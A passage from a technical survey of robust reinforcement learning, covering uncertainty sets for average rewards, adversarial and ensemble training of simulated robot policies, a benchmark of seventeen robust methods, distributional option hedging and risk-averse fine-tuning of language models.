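The ball covers some changes in the transition kernel, although it was not designed for them. If the new kernel's stationary distribution lies within c of the old one, the long-run average reward stays at or above the worst case. The ball also covers new states if their rewards are at least R_min, because the worst case already assigns probability c to the lowest reward.

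Slow shows how little change this may allow. If the probability of leaving the good state rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the share of time spent there falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The stationary distribution moves by 0.167, although no transition probability changes by more than 0.01. The average reward drops to 0.667, below the 0.8 that the criterion guarantees at c = 0.1.

The effect depends on how fast the process forgets its past. Suppose that one step under the old kernel shrinks the total variation distance between any two state distributions to at most κ times its size, and that the new kernel differs from the old by at most δ in every state. Let D be the distance between the two stationary distributions. One step leaves each of them unchanged under its own kernel. The difference between the kernels adds at most δ to the distance, and the old kernel shrinks the rest to at most κD. So D ≤ δ + κD,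 which gives

D ≤ δ/(1 − κ).

For Slow, κ is 0.98, so a radius of c = 0.1 covers kernel changes of up to 0.002. For Fast, κ is 0, so the same radius covers changes of up to 0.1. Changes of these sizes use the whole radius, so if the horizon is also finite or the starting state is unknown, c has to cover that effect as well as the kernel change.

A rectangular set of kernels with a total variation radius of 0.01 would include the change to Slow, which Qi and Liao's ball is too small to contain. However, the rectangular set would also let the adversary reduce the probability of returning from the bad state from 0.01 to 0. The process would then never recover, and the robust long-run average would be 0. The set therefore protects against a permanent failure that may be implausible.

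### Later work on average rewards and recorded data

The robust method appears to have remained a preprint. Qi lists it among the manuscripts in *Selected Manuscripts*, a list of his papers whose latest dated entries are from 2024, and the dblp bibliography lists it as a preprint. The *Annals of Statistics* accepted the companion paper by Liao and colleagues. Qi's list also includes a 2024 conference paper on offline learning with heavy-tailed rewards, which the bounded-reward theory excludes.

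Later research has weakened the coverage condition for ordinary average rewards. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, use pessimism and require data only on the actions of a target policy, such as the best one. Their setting has finitely many states and independent samples of each transition instead of trajectories. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the loss in average reward is at most

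√(|S|·h/m),

where h is the spread of the target policy's relative values. The data must include about m·μ(s) + T_hit² samples of the policy's action in each state s. Here μ(s) is the state's long-run share, and T_hit is the longest expected time to reach a suitably chosen central state.

For a process that switches like Slow but has rewards 0 and 1, h is 50 and T_hit is 100. A loss of 0.1 then requires m = 10,000, which means 5,000 samples for each state's long-run share, plus another 10,000 for the second term. A slowly mixing policy therefore takes many samples to learn even when its long-run behaviour is simple.

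The second term applies even to transient states, which the policy only passes through on its way to its long-run behaviour. Zurek and colleagues prove that data on the stationary distribution alone can be insufficient, no matter how much there is. A learner may have perfect data on a high-reward group of states but none on the state from which the policy must reach them, so it cannot tell which action leads there. The amount of data needed on transient states doesn't grow as the required accuracy increases.

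These results assume that the kernel is the same in the data and at deployment. Shi and Chi allow the kernel to change but use finite-horizon and discounted rewards, and the robust average-reward method of Lu, Chen and Si relies on a simulator. If a health app runs for years on a policy learned from a pilot study and its users' habits change, it would need elements of all three approaches.

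## Training robust neural policies and testing them under shift

The state of a simulated humanoid robot can consist of more than 100 continuous numbers, so a planner cannot list every state or find the worst next-state distribution for each one. Developers therefore train a neural network in a simulator and approximate the worst case by changing the simulator during training.

### Random simulators and trained adversaries

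Domain randomisation is the simplest such method. Before each training episode, the simulator draws physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength from fixed ranges. Training then maximises the policy's average return over those ranges, which is a weaker aim than maximising the robust value. Suppose 10% of training episodes have a slippery floor. A fast gait earns 100 on a normal floor and 20 on a slippery one, while a careful gait earns 85 on both. The fast gait averages 92, so training favours it. If half of the episodes had a slippery floor, its average would drop to 60 and training would favour the careful gait. The designer's choice of ranges and probabilities therefore determines how cautious the policy becomes, much as the radius of an uncertainty set does.

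Adversarial training replaces the random draws with a second network, which learns to lower the policy's return within a fixed limit. The two networks take turns learning. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary pushes on the robot's body. In ATLA, it alters the robot's observations, and other methods disturb the actions. An adversary directs training towards the policy's current weaknesses, but a policy that withstands it may still fail against a better-trained one.

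A third approach runs the policy in an ensemble of simulators with different parameters and gives more weight to those where it does badly. EPOpt, for example, trains on the worst fraction of runs, which amounts to optimizing CVaR over models.

### Two adversaries in one method

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine reweighted next states with a reweighted ensemble. Their method, RAPO, repeats four steps:

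1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator and record its transitions.
2. For each recorded state and action, sample several next states from the ensemble and compute a pessimistic target value from them.
3. Update the policy towards these targets with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each change.
4. Recompute the weights of the simulators in the ensemble.

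The second step uses the formula for KL sets from robust planning, with η = 1/θ and a budget ε in place of the radius:

target = r + γ { −(1/η) log mean[exp(−ηV(s′))] − ε/η }

The target lies between the mean and the lowest of the sampled values. Using the lowest value would usually exceed the budget, because putting all the probability on one of ten equally likely samples takes a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. The best η maximizes the expression in braces. It differs between states and actions, and a network called AdvNet predicts it. Since the expression is flat at its maximum, a small error δ in η changes the target only in proportion to δ².

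The paper's training loss does not fit this purpose because it trains AdvNet to lower the target, whereas the formula calls for a maximum over η. The term −ε/η also falls without limit as η approaches 0. The pseudocode adds a bisection search that moves each prediction to the budget. If that search were exact, AdvNet's prediction would hardly matter. Kim and Sreenath nevertheless found that replacing AdvNet with a search made the policy less robust, and they attributed this to the small number of search steps they could run.

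The fourth step gives simulator k the weight

w(k) ∝ ρ(k) exp(−βh(k)),

where ρ(k) is its original weight and h(k) is the policy's estimated value in it. The method raises β until the new weights reach a second KL budget, κ. Suppose that there are four equally weighted simulators and that the policy does worse in one of them and equally well in the other three. With κ = 0.2, the difficult simulator's share rises from 25% to 55%.

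Kim and Sreenath write that robustness is guaranteed beyond the sampled simulators, but the guarantee covers only changes in the weights of next states that those simulators produce. Each simulator in the ensemble is deterministic, and a KL adversary cannot add next states that none of them produces. A robot heavier than any in the ensemble moves to other states, so robustness to it has to be tested experimentally.

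In the main experiment, Kim and Sreenath scaled the mass, inertia, friction or motor torque of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO performed about as well as plain PPO. Outside that range, RAPO kept higher returns than RARL, EPOpt, and PPO with or without domain randomisation. Removing either part of the method weakened this advantage, and removing both caused the steepest decline.

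In a second experiment, a quadrotor had to move a load on a cable along a set path. Training covered loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The changed environment had a load of 0.5 kg, a cable of 1 m and disturbances drawn from ranges twice as large as in training.

| Method | Crashes after change | Tracking error after change (cm) | Tracking error in training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
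| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The tracking errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate, so RAPO's lead is probably larger than it appears. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, but rates of 12% and 16% are impossible with that number. If RAPO did complete 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. RAPO also needs more computation per step than PPO because it runs the whole ensemble.

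### Seventeen robust methods on the same tests

Studies of robust training tend to use different tasks and disturbances, so their results cannot be combined into a ranking. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust methods and six standard ones in one software library so that they can be compared directly.

The online methods, which learn by interacting with a simulator, include domain randomisation, RARL, ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC. ATLA-SA adds a memory of the last 100 steps and a penalty for reacting strongly to small changes in the observation. RSC rewrites experience to break coincidental links between features of the task. The offline methods, which learn from recorded data, include RFQI and versions of ATLA and RSC. RORL smooths the policy and its values around recorded states, and RAMBO trains a dynamics model to be unfavourable to the policy while still fitting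 the data. ROMB, FWM and PLR-PVL use learned models to generate possible futures. RAMU and SPiDR add safety constraints. The library's "DR-SAC" is SAC with domain randomisation and is unrelated to the distributionally robust method of the same name.

Chen and colleagues group the tests by six sources of shift: dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, delays, and the meaning of the scene, for example when the goal moves. A disturbance can be random, adversarial, fixed or time-varying, and several can act together.

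In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues evaluated 14 robust and six standard methods on walking, manipulation, maze and driving tasks. They trained each method in the ordinary environment, with only the disturbances that its own training procedure adds. They then froze the policies and tested them in 220 altered environments, 110 for online methods and 110 for offline ones, using five training runs per method and 20 episodes per condition. For the three walking robots, the alterations changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% at the mildest of four levels and by 40% at the most severe.

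To compare tasks, they convert each mean return R to a score:

score = 100 · (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, R_min is a random policy's return of −20 and R_max is an expert's return of 3,234, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. On one maze task, R_max is instead the return of the standard offline method IQL in the unchanged environment, so equal scores on different tasks need not mean equal skill.

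Robust methods scored higher on average than standard ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the severest, and both groups' scores fell along the way. Part of that lead comes from better underlying algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared methods with the standard algorithm on which each builds:

| Methods | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over average of standard methods |
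|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule: ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changed simulator: RARL, domain randomisation | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule: ATLA, RFQI, RORL | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data: RSC, RAMBO | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures: ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

Online methods improved more over their base algorithms than offline methods did. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets contain too little of what the tests change, and that having to guard against overestimated values also limits how much offline methods gain. In the last group, all three methods use IQL, and its strength accounts for most of the 9.8 points.

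The comparison has some weaknesses. The offline figures in the first column come from five methods, all built on IQL, because the tests included no matching base algorithm for RFQI, RORL or RAMBO. Online, ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for plain PPO, so longer training may explain some of their gain. For the walking robots, training with domain randomisation also included changes of up to 10%, which is the mildest test level.

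### Different shifts, different winners

In a second set of tests, Chen and colleagues applied 22 individual disturbances to Hopper, testing online and offline methods separately. Among the online methods, domain-randomised SAC led when the dynamics changed or the robot's actions took effect late, and ATLA-SA led when the disturbance affected observations or actions. Neither result follows from the methods' stated aims, since domain randomisation varies only physical parameters and ATLA-SA trains only against altered observations. The leading offline method also varied with the type of disturbance. Wibowo and colleagues had seen the same dependence in their small grid worlds. A designer therefore has to test a method against the expected shift rather than choose it by its label alone.

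Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, under compound shifts. On Hopper, they combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes of 119 newtons, noisy motors and delayed actions. On Pusher, in which a robot arm moves an object to a goal, the combination included changed physics, sensor noise, irregular control timing and a goal displaced by 25 cm. With all the shifts combined, both methods fell below half of their normal scores.

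Dynamics shifts caused the largest drop of any single source on both tasks. Delays were second for the hopping robot, reducing its score by about two thirds, because a late correction can make it fall. On Pusher, the moved goal was second and reduced the score by a quarter. These comparisons depend on how severe each disturbance was, and a heavier limb and a late action can't be measured in the same unit. The dynamics shift on Pusher was extreme, with link masses between 0.03 and 32 times their normal values. The results therefore don't establish that dynamics shifts are the most damaging in general.

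On a larger robotic system, Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, to insert a battery into a computer mouse using two robot arms. At the highest level tested, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% with blurred images. Brightening altered the images about seven times as much as blurring but had almost no effect on performance, so the size of a change in the input is a poor guide to the damage it does. In a drawer-opening task, policies trained with domain randomisation and with SPiDR opened the drawer equally often, but only those trained with SPiDR usually stayed within the limit on joint strain.

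### What a simulator leaves out

All of these tests ran in simulation, including those with the humanoid and the robot arms. A disturbed simulator changes only the quantities its designer selected. Wear on a real robot may loosen a joint, heat a motor and delay a signal at once, in a combination no one thought to include. A policy can do well in all 220 altered environments and still fail on a real robot because they all model ground contact incorrectly.

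Average scores also depend on which disturbances the benchmark includes and how it weights them, not on how often they occur in use. Measurements from real machines can help show which disturbance levels are realistic. Logs from the two-armed platform showed an action delay of 83 milliseconds, which matches the second of the benchmark's four levels, so the higher levels test longer delays than that machine normally experiences. The score on that platform measured how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the robot inserted the battery.

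Testing can also miss rare failures. Five training runs with 20 episodes each give 100 episodes per condition. If every policy fails in 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that none of those 100 episodes will include a failure.

### Hedging an option with a learned distribution

Distributional methods can be tested on option hedging, a finance problem in which the best policy can be computed. A bank that has sold a call option must pay its customer if the share price is above a fixed level when the option expires. To limit its losses, the bank buys and sells the share until then, and every trade costs money. Deep hedging uses simulated price paths to train a neural network to choose these trades, usually for one risk measure fixed in advance.

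In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) learn the quantiles of the final profit or loss, then apply the risk measure as a set of weights on those quantiles. CVaR at level α puts a weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α of outcomes and 0 on the rest. The same learned distribution can therefore be used with several risk measures.

In their experiments, they hedge one 30-day option, trading on ten or thirty dates, under three models of the share price. They compute reference hedges by dynamic programming with a running total, following Bäuerle and Ott. The table gives the CVaR of the result as a percentage of the initial share price, for ten trading dates, trading costs of 1% and the simplest price model. All values are negative because they exclude the price the customer paid for the option.

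| Hedge | CVaR at level 0.5 | CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming reference | −4.20 | −5.11 |
| Learned by policy search | −4.20 | −5.17 |
| CVaR applied afresh on each date | −4.55 | −5.54 |
| Textbook "delta" hedge, which ignores costs | −4.96 | −5.98 |
| No hedge | −4.59 | −10.45 |

With ten trading dates, policy search came within 2% of the reference in all twelve combinations of price model and risk measure that had a reference. The third row shows that using nested risk when static risk is the goal makes the result 8.4% worse at both levels. The gap between the two measures depends on how often the bank trades. For a delta hedge without costs, going from 5 to 100 trading dates improved the static CVaR at level 0.5 from −0.64 to −0.15 but worsened the nested CVaR from −0.93 to −1.32.

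The CVaR level used in training also matters. After shorter training under the same price model, a hedge trained at level 0.5 scored −7.46 at level 0.1, while a hedge trained at level 0.1 scored −5.25.

Estimates of the far tail were much less reliable. Cherrat and colleagues trained one network to predict the quantiles for a given hedge and used its predictions to estimate nine risk measures. All nine estimates were too optimistic, with errors of at most 3.8% for measures close to the mean, about 12% for CVaR at level 0.01, and over 20% for the most risk-averse entropic measure.

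Using such a network to rank possible trades worked better, because an error shared by all the trades doesn't necessarily change their order. In a version where trades were made in whole lots and each carried a fee, this planner started from a rounded delta hedge. It closed 79% to 95% of the gap to the reference under entropic measures, and 86% for CVaR at level 0.1. For CVaR at level 0.5 it closed 28%, which fell to 3% after the threshold was repeatedly adjusted.

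The study used no market data, and it trained and tested each hedge under the same price model. Its results therefore show how the hedges handle unfavorable price paths under a known model, but not how they would perform in a market that behaves differently.

### Tail risk in language models

A language model can also do well on average but occasionally produce bad outcomes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it to write responses that score well on a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average score with a CVaR at one fixed level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model for a range of levels, so a user can choose the level when running it.

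The level α is an extra input that adjusts some of the model's parameters. For each prompt, the objective is the CVaR of the score over the model's possible responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The threshold formula expresses the CVaR as an average, and a small network predicts the threshold from the prompt and α.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of a safety score, where higher is better:

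| Model | Level 0.2 | Level 0.4 | Level 0.6 | Level 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with adjustable level | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Fixed model trained at level 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Fixed model trained at level 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separate ones, but so does the single fixed model trained at level 0.1. The fixed model is never more than 0.06 behind the adjustable one, which is well within the variation between training runs. Caution did not measurably reduce performance on this task, so there was little reason to adjust it. The adjustable level was more useful for writing positive film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at level 0.8 and the cautious fixed model scored 0.79, although the variation between runs was about 0.2.

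The safety score comes from an automated model that also guided the training. As a check, Liu and colleagues had a different language model judge the responses. It rated the separate models' responses better in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons on the safety task.

This objective takes the worst responses to each prompt but averages over prompts, so it gives no extra weight to the prompts the model handles worst. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses this with an adversary over groups of prompts, such as groups of similar difficulty.
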